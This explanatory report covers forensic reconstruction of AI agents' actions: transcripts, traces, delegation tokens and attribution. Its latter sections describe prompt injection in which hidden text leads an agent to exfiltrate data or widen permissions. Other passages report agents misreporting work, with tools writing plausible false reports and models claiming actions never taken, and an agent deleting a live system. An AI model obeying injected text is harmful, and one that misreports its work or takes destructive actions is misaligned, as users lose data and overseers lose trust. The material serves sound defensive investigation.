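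Even a good method of linking events works only if the logs still contain them. Inam and colleagues cite estimates of 1 to 33 gigabytes of audit logs per machine per day, and many companies keep them for only a few months or even days. In the survey's tests, dropping redundant events and compressing the rest fitted about a year and a half of logs into the space that three days had taken. But dropping events can discard evidence. With the two most aggressive methods, the share of attack sequences that one detection program found fell from 87 percent to 14 percent.

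Li and colleagues saw the effect of missing events when they studied more than 10,000 serious security alerts, most of which the company's existing tool had handled badly. In one case, someone had downloaded an archive containing a file that looked like a text document, renamed the file as a program script, and run it. The logs had no record of the script running, so a conventional search led back only to harmless programs. But the text of a command still showed the renaming, from which an investigator could find the original file.

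SherAgent, the researchers' own system, uses a language model to look for clues in commands and file paths. If it connects two events without a recorded link, it labels the connection a "potential correlation", which helps readers separate evidence from inference. It found the origin of the attack in 92.2 percent of test cases, 31.1 percentage points more than the company's existing tool, which also used a language model. When people checked the older tool's work, they confirmed a success rate of 64.7 percent. Its self-reported rate was much higher because it wrote plausible reports that were wrong. Most of the alerts concerned attacks on cloud servers, so the results may not apply to an employee misusing legitimate access.

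*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) approaches the semantic gap from the user's side. It presents MAP, which describes recorded actions at four levels: the physical input, its effect on the interface, the method it belongs to, and the goal. Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S differ at the lowest level, but both count as saving at higher levels. Fixed rules supply many of the lower-level labels, while a language model assigns the methods and goals.

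Across 2,342 actions by people and AI agents, MAP's labels matched those of human annotators 77 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the type of label. The labels are useful for summarising a long recording, but too unreliable for an investigator to accept without checking the underlying actions. A goal in MAP, such as "Export spreadsheet as PDF", describes the task rather than the person's motive for doing it.

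The same study found that people's recordings contained corrections, requests for help and recoveries from mistakes that agents' recordings often lacked. These details could help an investigator. If the employee had typed one address, deleted it and chosen Moreau's, an accidental click would be a less likely explanation. But only fairly close monitoring would capture this.

### How far examiners agree

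The result also depends on who examines the evidence. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave the same evidence file to 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, the file held the usual contents of a work computer, such as documents, email, chats and browsing records, and the scenario was a leak of confidential information. The researchers chose eleven traces in advance and counted how many each examiner reported. Some traces were harder to find than others, but none was complex.

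No examiner found all eleven. About two-thirds found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer.

The examiners also received different information about the suspect. One group read that the suspect had confessed, another read that the suspect had sided with the workers in a wage conflict, and a third read information that pointed to innocence. A control group received only the scenario. The examiners who expected innocence found the fewest traces. Those who read about the wage conflict found significantly more, while the confession made little difference compared with the control group.

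Agreement was low even among examiners who received the same information. Sunde and Dror measured it with a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.667 counts as inadequate. For the traces examiners observed, the highest score in any group was 0.51. Bias from the background information therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement among examiners.

Examiners can often search a computer in several ways, and the NIST review notes that two examiners can find different information and both be correct. But an examiner who misses a trace may also miss the event it records. In the customer file case, an examiner who never looked at the file system's journal or compared the hashes might report that the employee had emailed Moreau an agenda.

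Sunde and Dror recommend giving examiners only the background they need for the task and testing them with fake cases they believe are real. Experience may be a poor guide to which examiners to trust. Forensic Resources' *Results from a Black Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* reports that, in a separate test, completing a certification programme was the only attribute associated with better scores. Working full time as an examiner or having testified in court was not associated with better scores.

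## Reconstructing what an agent did

An employee's traces are mostly by-products of their work, but an agent needs a record of its earlier steps to function. The model retains nothing between requests, so the runtime must resend the earlier calls and results each time it runs the model. If the runtime also saves this history to disk, for instance so a conversation can continue the next day, the investigator gets a session transcript. Its completeness depends on the product and its settings.

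### The OpenClaw experiments

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what the AI agent OpenClaw leaves on disk. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It sends each request to a language model and carries out the model's tool calls, which can read and write files, run commands, control a web browser or send email.

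The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then set up a virtual machine running Debian Linux and performed actions one at a time, such as installing OpenClaw, sending it a text or voice message, adding a calendar event and having it start a second agent. After each action they saved an image of the whole disk. A program compared each image with the one before it and listed every file or folder that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out changes that the operating system makes on its own, opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had done.

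This method shows which actions leave which traces, and an examiner can use the resulting list in a real case. Nearly all the traces specific to OpenClaw were in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. In the employee's case, the investigator had to combine records from a file server, a laptop and a mail server.

Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five classes, which they call planes:

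| Class | What it covers | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent arrived at its choices | Reasoning text returned by the model's provider; changes of model during a session |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was set up to do and allowed to do | Settings file and its backups, persona files, stored credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What the agent had accumulated | Daily memory notes, a profile of the user, a search index |
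| Communication | Who told the agent what, and through which channel | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs, records of subagents |

They call the session transcript the "single richest forensic artifact" because it bears on all five classes. It is a text file with one record per line, and each record has an identifier and a field for its parent's identifier. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from an index, but leaves the contents on disk.

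The transcript can also contain more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends only the final answer to the messaging app, while the tool calls and intermediate text stay in the transcript. An investigator therefore can't assume that the user knew about a step just because it appears there.

### One email as a sequence of records

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw over Telegram to send the renewal list to Moreau. The details below are invented, but the record types and their fields are the ones Gruber and Hilgert found.

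| Time | Record in the transcript | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:52 | User message | The sender's Telegram name, handle and numeric ID, and the request |
| 14:01:58 | Tool call `call_01` | Tool `read`, with the path `contacts.md` |
| 14:01:58 | Result for `call_01` | The file's text, which lists one J. Moreau in the sales team and another at an outside firm; no error |
| 14:02:11 | Tool call `call_02` | Tool `exec`, with a command that emails `customers_2026.csv` to `j.moreau@outside-firm.example` |
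| 14:02:13 | Result for `call_02` | The mail program's output, exit code 0, duration 1,840 milliseconds |
| 14:02:16 | Assistant message | A reply to the user that the list has gone out |

Each result repeats the identifier of its call, so the investigator doesn't have to match them by time. OpenClaw's separate runtime log also records the start and end of each tool call under the same identifier, so it provides a second source for as long as it exists.

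The sequence shows how the wrong address could have got into the message, which the ordinary records of an employee's work did not. The agent had just read a file that contained both Moreaus' addresses. Learning as much about an employee would have required keystroke monitoring or a screen image. The records still don't explain why the agent picked the wrong address.

They also differ in how strongly they support the conclusion that the email went out. An exit code of 0 normally means that the mail program reported success, and only the mail server's log would show what happened to the message afterwards. The agent's closing reply is weaker evidence, since a model can report an action it never took. *AgentDFIR*, a small open-source tool for investigating agents, builds this distinction into its output by giving each action one of six labels:

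- requested: a person asked for it
- reported: the model wrote that it happened
- observed: the transcript contains a tool-call record
- corroborated: independent evidence from the computer or network confirms it
- contradicted: evidence from the computer shows that it did not occur
- unknown: the evidence is insufficient

If the transcript were the only evidence, Moreau's email would still count as "observed". If the agent had only written that it sent the list, and the transcript contained no matching call, the label would remain "reported".

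### Scheduled jobs and subagents

An agent may also act without an immediate request from a user. OpenClaw keeps its scheduled jobs in one file and appends the time and outcome of each run to another, so an investigator can check whether a scheduled job triggered an action that didn't follow a user message. Some jobs run in the main session, but an investigator who reads only that transcript may miss the jobs that run in their own sessions.

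OpenClaw can also start a subagent, a temporary agent that handles part of a task in a separate session. The parent agent's transcript then contains a call with the subagent's instructions and the identifier of the new session, which an investigator can use to find the subagent's transcript. That transcript labels the instructions "user", although the parent agent wrote them. An investigator who read only the subagent's transcript could wrongly attribute the instructions to a person.

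OpenClaw also keeps a short register of subagents, but its entries may disappear as soon as the task ends, or after an hour by default. A subagent's transcript often remains on disk after OpenClaw removes it from the session index.

The same request to an agent can leave different traces because the model's choices vary between runs. A request for a reminder may lead to a new scheduled job or to an edit in a file of recurring tasks, so an investigator has to check both places.

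### What the study could not recover

The most important missing item was the full context given to the model when it chose an action. OpenClaw, a widely used runtime, assembles this context from standing instructions, memory notes, other files, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. It sends the context to the model's provider but does not keep a copy, although a runtime could store it exactly.

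OpenClaw sometimes stores a report on how it put the context together. Gruber and Hilgert found that this report may be missing or may describe only the latest state of the session. When present, it lists the files that went into the context and how many characters came from each, but not their text. It also names the available tools without their full descriptions.

Suppose that on the day of the email, a memory note said "Moreau" meant the contact at the outside firm, and the user has since corrected it. If the agent read or edited the note with its own tools, the transcript would contain the earlier text. But OpenClaw can also insert memory notes into the context without a tool call, and a person can change them in a text editor. The investigator might then have only the corrected file, with a recent modification time. Backups of the settings file help to date changes in the agent's permissions,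 but only approximately.

In long conversations, OpenClaw eventually replaces older messages in the context with a summary and marks the point in the transcript. The investigator can still read the original messages, but after that point the model was working from the summary. The reasoning text was also incomplete, because several providers return only summaries or encrypted versions of it.

The study covers one fast-changing product on one operating system. The researchers examined disks but not working memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces last.

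### AutoGen and its missing action records

Other agent software may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with a 2024 study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of cooperating agents. In that study, Walker and colleagues searched disks, working memory and network traffic, but recovered no structured record of tool calls or of tasks passed between agents.

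The researchers recovered the scripts that defined the agents, including their instructions and model settings. From these, an investigator could have learned what the agents were set up to do, but not what they did. The conversation existed only in working memory, and the researchers found fragments of the model's responses there in some tasks but not others. The network captures showed connections to OpenAI, which hosted the model, but encryption hid the contents.

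AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging, which explains part of the gap. Gruber and Hilgert add that Walker and colleagues used traditional forensic methods and did not look specifically for structured action records or reasoning text. The result therefore reflects both AutoGen and the search method. It still shows that an agent framework does not guarantee a usable action log. Without one, the investigator must rely on the operating system's traces, as in the employee's case.

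### What observability tools record by default

Companies that run agents as a service often have another source, the observability tools with which engineers find slow or failing steps. These tools record a run as a trace, a set of timed steps called spans, which can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for such data, has conventions for generative AI. If the agent had the dedicated email function from the original customer file example, a trace might look like this (times and tool names invented):

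```
invoke_agent office-assistant       14:01:53.0   23.1 s
  chat                              14:01:53.1    4.8 s
  execute_tool search_contacts      14:01:58.0    0.2 s
  chat                              14:01:58.3   13.0 s
  execute_tool send_email           14:02:11.4    1.8 s
  chat                              14:02:13.3    2.7 s
```

The outer span covers the whole run. Each `chat` span is a request to the model, and each `execute_tool` span is a tool call. The nesting connects the email to this run, even if the same agent was serving fifty other users at the time.

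The trace above does not name the recipient or the file. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, tracing software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Capturing the arguments and results of tool calls is also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* applies the same approach to the outer span.

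| Part of the run | Recorded without opting in, where available | Recorded only after opting in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Name, identifier, version, conversation identifier | Standing instructions |
| Model request | Model name, number of tokens (units of text) in and out, reason the model stopped | Messages to and from the model, definitions of the available tools |
| Tool call | Tool name, call identifier, type of any error | Arguments and result |
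| Document search | Identifier of the data source | Search text and documents found |

An investigator reading a default trace would therefore learn that the agent called `send_email` at 14:02:11 and that the call took 1.8 seconds, but not who the recipient was, which an ordinary mail server log would at least record. Turning on argument logging after the incident would not recover the arguments of earlier calls.

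Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, leaves the text of prompts and answers out of its traces by default. According to its *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)*, the traces include token counts, the model's identifier, delays, tool names and the reason the model stopped. An administrator has to set `capture_content = True` to add the text.

For live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes of it, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace. This protects customers' data better, but an investigator needs access to both the trace and the separate store, and OpenTelemetry's conventions do not yet define a standard format for the reference.

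The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The defaults described here come from the text from before the move, and developers may still change them.

Adoption of OpenTelemetry is growing. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic had added a public beta export of OpenTelemetry traces to its developer platform in October. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that connecting each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, and describes a test of whether agents can do much of that work.

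### How much a typed call reveals

Even when a company records every argument, the value of the record depends on the tool. The three invented calls below all fit a declared format:

```
refund_order(order_id="A-1047", amount=40.00, currency="EUR")
run_shell(command="bash tidy_up.sh")
browser_click(x=812, y=446)
```

| Call | What software can read from the fields | What the investigator still needs |
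|---|---|---|
| Refund function | Which order, how much money, which currency | The function's code at the time, and the payment system's record of the refund |
| Shell command | That the agent ran a script with this name | The script's contents at the time, and a record of what it did |
| Browser click | The position of the click | An image or description of the page, and the website's record of the result |

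The refund function comes closest to the promise of typed calls, because software can search for or block refunds by amount. But what a call does still depends on the function's code. If `refund_order` also cancelled the customer's subscription, the arguments would not show it.

The only type constraint on a shell command is that it must be text. Sometimes the text is informative enough, as in the PocketOS case, where it contained the instruction to delete a volume. But an investigator can learn almost nothing about what the agent did from `bash tidy_up.sh`. If the agent wrote the script with a file tool earlier in the session, the transcript will contain its text. If the script came with a downloaded project, the investigator has to find the file as it was when the agent ran it. The script may delete files, contact a server or start other programs, and none of these steps will appear as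 a tool call.

A logged browser click reveals even less, since the button at the recorded position could be "Cancel" or "Delete account". This is the same UI activity that made the employee's work hard to reconstruct. However, a model that chooses clicks by position normally receives a screenshot first. If the runtime keeps these screenshots, the investigator has something close to screen capture for an employee, without the same intrusion into a worker's privacy. But a screenshot would not have shown the invisible "Transfer" button in the earlier example of Bob, the office clerk.

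Agents' calls therefore have a typed format, but the types only sometimes show what a call does. A company can improve its records by giving agents narrow functions for the actions that matter most, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This sacrifices some flexibility, because much of the appeal of a shell or a browser is that the agent can do things nobody has written a function for.

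### Matching tool calls with system events

Another way to find out what a shell command did is to monitor the computer while the command runs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in the tracing built into agent frameworks, which "a single shell command escapes". Monitoring the operating system can show which files and programs were involved, but not what the model was asked to do, so AgentSight collects both kinds of information and links them.

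It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of these programs captures the messages between agent and model at the encryption library, where they are still readable. Another records program starts, file openings and network connections by the agent and by every program descended from it. AgentSight then looks for three kinds of link between a model's response and a system event:

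- The program that caused the event descends from the agent.
- The event follows the response within a short window, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

For `bash tidy_up.sh`, this would show which programs the script started and which files they opened. The method is similar to UIScope's, but it links system events to the model's response instead of an employee's clicks. AgentSight then passes the combined sequence to a second language model, which judges whether the events fit the task.

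In one test, Zheng and colleagues told a programming agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. The monitoring tool AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the whole path from the web page to the outgoing data. A second model, used to analyze the events, gave the sequence a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

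AgentSight added an average of 2.9 percent to the running time of three programming tasks, with a range of 0.4 to 4.9 percent. Each task was run three times with and without it.

One planted attack shows that the method can work, but not how often it links the wrong events or raises a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together "definitively establish" causal relationships, which is too strong a claim for a method that relies partly on timing. AgentSight also monitors only the computer it runs on. In the PocketOS case, it could have captured the command that sent the deletion request, but not what Railway's servers did with it.

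The same kernel technology is now available in more mature software. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation, which measures requests, errors and delays in Linux applications without changes to their source code. It is a general monitoring tool, not a successor to AgentSight. *AgentDFIR* is closer to AgentSight in purpose, but it can do the matching after the event. It compares an agent's transcript with logs that the operating system or security software has already kept, marks tool calls as corroborated or contradicted, and lists agent programs and connections missing from the transcript. This works only if the company was collecting those logs before the incident.

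### The scan of six agent projects

OpenClaw and AutoGen are only two examples, and there is little direct evidence of how well agent software in general records actions. As an indirect measure, Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, their group's program for searching source code for security weaknesses. The projects were OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, Generative Agents and MLAgentBench.

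Agent Audit rated 269 of the scan's 617 findings (44 percent) as critical. About 64 percent of all findings fell under "tool misuse", meaning a tool function accepted input from the model without checking it. An attacker who can influence the model might then be able to run commands or extract data.

Nian and colleagues state that these are security findings, not measurements of auditability. They argue that software without basic security is unlikely to meet the more demanding requirements of an audit. This is plausible where a weakness would let an attacker change the log or act without being logged. But a tool can accept any command the model writes and still log every command in full, so the number of findings is a poor guide to what an investigator could reconstruct.

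OpenClaw illustrates the difference. Gruber and Hilgert could recover its tool calls with their arguments and results. Yet when Nian and colleagues scanned a later version, 31 confirmed findings and 34 that needed manual review remained after automatic filtering, including commands that ran without isolation from the rest of the computer.

The filtering removed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because they concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants its extensions on purpose. That is a reason for caution about the 617 too, only 134 of which were in the tool's highest confidence tier. The missing logs in AutoGen and the opt-in arguments in OpenTelemetry are fewer in number, but they more directly affect whether an investigator will find a usable record.

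## Establishing who acted and on whose authority

Once the investigator knows how the customer file reached Moreau, they have to find out who was responsible for sending it. With an employee, this mostly means identifying the person who was using an account. With an agent, the investigator also has to distinguish what each person, company and piece of software contributed to the email.

### From an account to a person

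A login record shows that someone supplied the right password, and perhaps a code from a phone, but not who did. If the email sent at 1:52 p.m. came from `sales@company.example`, an account whose password six people know, even an accurate mail server log may not show which of them sent it. The investigator can look up which computer connected to the account and who normally uses that computer, then check the staff rota to see who was working at the time.

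A login with a stolen password appears in the log under the victim's name. In the Akhter case, Sohaib gave Muneeb a complainant's password, and any login with it would have appeared under the complainant's name. Typical signs of theft are an unfamiliar device, an unusual location, or activity at a time when the account's owner was provably elsewhere. If the intruder controls the owner's laptop, though, the device and location will look normal.

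Even if a login came from an employee's own laptop, a colleague may have used it while the employee was at lunch. Door-badge records, security cameras, phone locations and other activity in the same session can help rule this out. For example, if someone used the same browser to check the employee's bank balance at 1:50 and write to the employee's sister at 1:54, a colleague is unlikely to have sent a disputed email at 1:52. None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. People lend badges, and a fingerprint shows who unlocked a laptop but not who was typing twenty minutes later. Investigators therefore look for agreement among several sources that one person could not easily have faked together.

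Much of this evidence exists because an employee has a body and can be in only one place at a time. An agent doesn't walk through doors or appear on cameras, and fifty copies of it may be running at once under one account. An investigator therefore has to rely almost entirely on software to learn which agent acted.

### The identities behind an agent's action

Suppose that Keller, a sales manager, asked an agent called `office-assistant` to send the renewal list. A useful record would keep six identities apart:

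| Identity | In the example | What the investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | Keller | Whether anyone requested the email, and whom to interview |
| Agent instance | The particular run of `office-assistant` that handled the request | Which of several simultaneous runs sent the email |
| Model version | The exact model that chose the tool call | Whether a model update changed the agent's behaviour, and which model to test |
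| Agent's instructions | The operator's standing instructions at 14:02 | Whether the operator had forbidden outside recipients |
| Tool | `send_email`, with its version and publisher | Whether the fault lay in the tool's code |
| Credential | The token that the mail server accepted | What the agent was able to do, and who gave it that access |

These can change independently, and different parties may control them. A company may switch to a new model overnight while the agent keeps its name, instructions and access. Nian and colleagues describe a typical chain of responsibility that runs from the user to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged ability the agent can load), a tool and an outside service, sometimes with a human approval in between. An employee who sends a file also relies on other people's software, but the same person receives the request, decides what to do and clicks Send.

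In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68 percent said their organisations could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity, according to *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (March 2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Forty-three percent used shared service accounts for agents, and 31 percent let agents operate under a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that only 36 percent gave an agent a dedicated identity. The figures overlap because many organisations use several methods.

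When agents share a service account, investigators can't tell from the account which agent acted. The problem is worse when an agent uses a person's identity. If an agent sent email as Keller, the mail log would list Keller as the sender, and an investigator who did not know about the agent would have no reason to doubt it.

Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. It benefits from alarming results, so the 68 percent is best treated as a rough indication. The figure also reflects respondents' opinions, since nobody tested whether their organisations could tell the actions apart. The answers about account types are probably more reliable, because they concern how the respondents' systems are set up.

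### Delegation tokens, step by step

One way to keep the identities apart is to give the agent a credential that names both the agent and the person it works for. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a design based on OpenID Connect, a protocol that websites use to let people sign in with an account they hold elsewhere. For Keller's request, it would work as follows:

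1. Keller logs in to the company's identity provider, the service that checks who users are. The provider issues a signed ID token for Keller, as in any ordinary login.
2. Keller, or software working in the background, registers `office-assistant` with the provider. The agent gets an agent-ID token, which contains at least an identifier and may also describe the system's capabilities and limits.
3. Keller signs a delegation token. It refers to the two earlier tokens and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
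4. The agent presents the delegation token to the mail service, which checks it before granting access.

Now suppose that `office-assistant` hands the job to a second agent, `mail-agent`. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define how a program can swap one token for another that suits the next service. `mail-agent` sends the company's authorisation server the token it received, which represents Keller, along with a token for itself. If company policy allows it, the server issues a combined token like this one (names and values invented):

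```
{"iss": "https://login.company.example",
 "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
 "exp": 1794492300,
 "scope": "mail.send",
 "sub": "keller@company.example",
 "act": {"sub": "mail-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "office-assistant"}}}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. The token expires at 14:05 UTC and permits only sending mail. The outer `sub` (subject) is the person the agent acts for. The outer `act` is the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it is the previous one. An investigator can therefore read the `act` fields from the inside out to see that Keller's authority passed to `office-assistant` and then to `mail-agent`.

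The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token contains Keller's name and no `act` field, so the mail service cannot distinguish the agent from Keller. This happens if the program sends Keller's token without one of its own. A small difference in configuration therefore determines whether the mail service receives any indication that an agent was involved.

### What a token proves

If the server signed the token, an investigator can confirm that nobody altered it and that the server had recorded a delegation from Keller that covered sending mail at 14:02. Ordinary mail logs lack this information, but it supports fewer conclusions than it may seem to.

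Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. The `act` field identifies the agent that was supposed to use the token, so a thief who copied the token would appear in the log under that agent's name. The token also does not show that Keller wanted this particular email, since `mail.send` permits a message to anyone. In the PocketOS case, a token meant for managing web domains could also delete databases.

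Narrower permissions would help. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the limits in plain language, a model translate them into machine-readable rules, and the user review the result. They also suggest asking the user to confirm unusual or risky actions, but warn that people who see too many such requests approve them without reading. A logged approval would therefore be good evidence that Keller clicked a button, but weaker evidence of having noticed the recipient.

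The timing of an authorisation can also be misleading. Jones and colleagues note that exchanging a token does not tightly link the old token to the new one. If Keller cancelled the original at 14:00, the derived token might still work at 14:02, much as Muneeb Akhter's access outlasted his job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of current proposals, describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. After Keller's cancellation, a shared agent might still have had access through a colleague's authorisation.

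The token also has the same weakness as human logins. If someone stole Keller's password and set up the delegation, every link in the chain would be technically valid and lead to Keller. A token covers only the moment of authorisation. Nian and colleagues point out that knowing who was permitted to act does not establish who caused an outcome, so the investigator still needs the record of actions.

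Existing specifications, including RFC 8693, also do not define one consistent way to represent delegation relationships, so companies rely on their own conventions (McGuinness, 2026). *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness's draft standard from April, proposes separate fields for the registered software, the person who gave the authority and the party using it.

### A product that records both names

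Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, separates agents from people in part of its audit log. According to Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, when one of its own agents acts for someone, the log records the agent's details in the user field and the person's in a separate delegator field. Another field shows whether the agent worked in `interactive` mode, meaning a person was present and approved the action, or `autonomous` mode, meaning a system event triggered it.

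A query for Keller in the user field would return only what Keller did directly. To find everything done under Keller's authority, an investigator also has to search the delegator field.

Coverage is still incomplete. Datadog's chat agent fills in the new fields when a person uses it on its own page, but not when they open it in a side panel. Agents built with Datadog's own agent builder do not fill them in yet. In the log, agents built by customers or other companies look the same as any other program using the same access keys. So the separation works best where one company controls both the agent and the log.

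### Prompt injection and authorship

Suppose instead that Keller asked the agent only to summarize the morning's email, but one message contained hidden text telling it to send the customer list to Moreau, and it obeyed. Every identity in the token would be correct, because the agent sent the list while working for Keller and had permission to send mail. But Keller never asked it to send the list, and none of the fields identifies the person who wrote the hidden text.

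Fraudsters do much the same to employees. For example, a caller claims to be the finance director and asks a sales assistant for the customer list. The assistant sends the file from their own account and laptop, but the request came from a stranger. In both cases the investigator has to establish separately who acted and who gave the instruction.

The agent may leave better evidence of what the author wrote. If the runtime kept the context, it contains the exact hidden text and the tool result that brought it in. The investigator can find the original message and try to trace its sender, who may have used a throwaway account. A phone call to an employee may leave no evidence except the employee's memory of it, but the employee can usually say that the call was the reason for sending the file. Hidden text in an agent's context does not prove that the text caused the action, though an investigator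 may be able to test this by running the agent again without it.

A company can hold an employee partly responsible for skipping a required call-back to the finance director. If an agent skips the call, that share of the blame falls on the people and companies behind the agent, because the agent itself cannot be held responsible.

An injection can also corrupt the evidence of who authorised what. South and colleagues warn that an attack could lead a model to write or accept a broader permission than the user intended. If Keller approved the rule without spotting the change, the log would show that Keller had authorised it. The attack might also make the agent reveal its credentials, which 81 percent of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents considered possible. The attacker could then send the email without the agent, and the mail log would still name `mail-agent`. An email in the server's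 log with no matching tool call in the agent's session transcript suggests that someone else used the token.

### Identifying the agent after the logs are gone

Text written by agents often gets separated from their logs, for example when someone pastes a report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to identify from the text alone which agent wrote each passage. The method, implicit execution tracing, gives each agent a secret key that slightly changes how likely the model is to choose each token (unit of text). The changes are too small for a reader to notice, but they add up over a long passage.

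An auditor who holds a register of all the keys can then calculate how well each part of the text fits each agent:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)]

Here xⱼ(a) measures how well the token at position j fits agent a's key, and w is the number of tokens in the averaging window. The auditor moves the window along the text and compares the best-fitting agent's score with the runner-up's. A lasting change in the gap suggests that one agent stopped writing and another began.

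In tests with four to six agents, the watermarking method assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. Language models that had to guess from the text alone got less than a third right. Older watermarking methods, adapted to the task, reached 74 to 84 percent, so most of the improvement over guessing came from using any watermark. The watermarks did not significantly change the accuracy of a small model on two sets of mathematics problems.

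The results were much weaker when the task was to find the agent responsible for a failure. The test used transcripts of failed group tasks in which annotators had identified the agent at fault. With all names removed, the method found that agent in only 21.5 to 24.5 percent of cases, and without the method's marks the figure was at most 4.2 percent. Even with every name in place, the three procedures tested succeeded in only 33 to 54 percent of cases. The low figure with names removed therefore reflects both the missing names and the difficulty of deciding whose mistake mattered.

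The method also works only if it is set up beforehand, every agent cooperates, and someone keeps the register. Heavy rewriting removes the marks, and the researchers did not test the method against people who try to remove or forge them. It would help very little in the customer file case. The attachment came from a database, so no agent generated its text, and a two-line covering note would have few tokens to score. Even a clear match would show who wrote the note but not who sent it.

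### Rules that decide responsibility in advance

Financial regulators faced a version of this problem before language models could trade. Article 26 of the EU's regulation on markets in financial instruments requires transaction reports to identify the people and computer algorithms responsible for the investment decision and for carrying it out. A recital in *RTS 22* (2016), a draft of the detailed rules, explains that a person or algorithm can be responsible for market abuse by determining how to carry out an order.

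The detailed rule for investment decisions appears in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's copy of *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. A firm that trades on its own account, or has discretion over a client's money, must name the person or algorithm that made the decision. If several people decided together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. The firm must give each algorithm a designation unique to its code or trading strategy, use it consistently, and never reassign it.

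Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder to choose a convenient culprit after a loss. The naming rule would be harder to apply to an agent, because the same code can behave quite differently with a new model or new standing instructions. A designation that covered only the code would leave out much of what determined the decision. The reporting format may also change, since ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends merging three reporting regimes into one and leaves the new templates for later.

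California bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The law bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted alone, but they can still present evidence about causation and about whether they could have foreseen the harm. If a customer sued over the leaked file, the company could try to show that a flaw in someone else's tool sent the file to the wrong address, and it would need the six identities to do so. Courts elsewhere may reach a similar result without a special law. South and colleagues describe how Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot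 had told the public, and lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's infrastructure.

### The dispute over Kiro

People can disagree about responsibility even when they broadly agree on who acted, as they did after a December 2025 outage of a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

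Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second incident. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same mistake, an AI agent made it.

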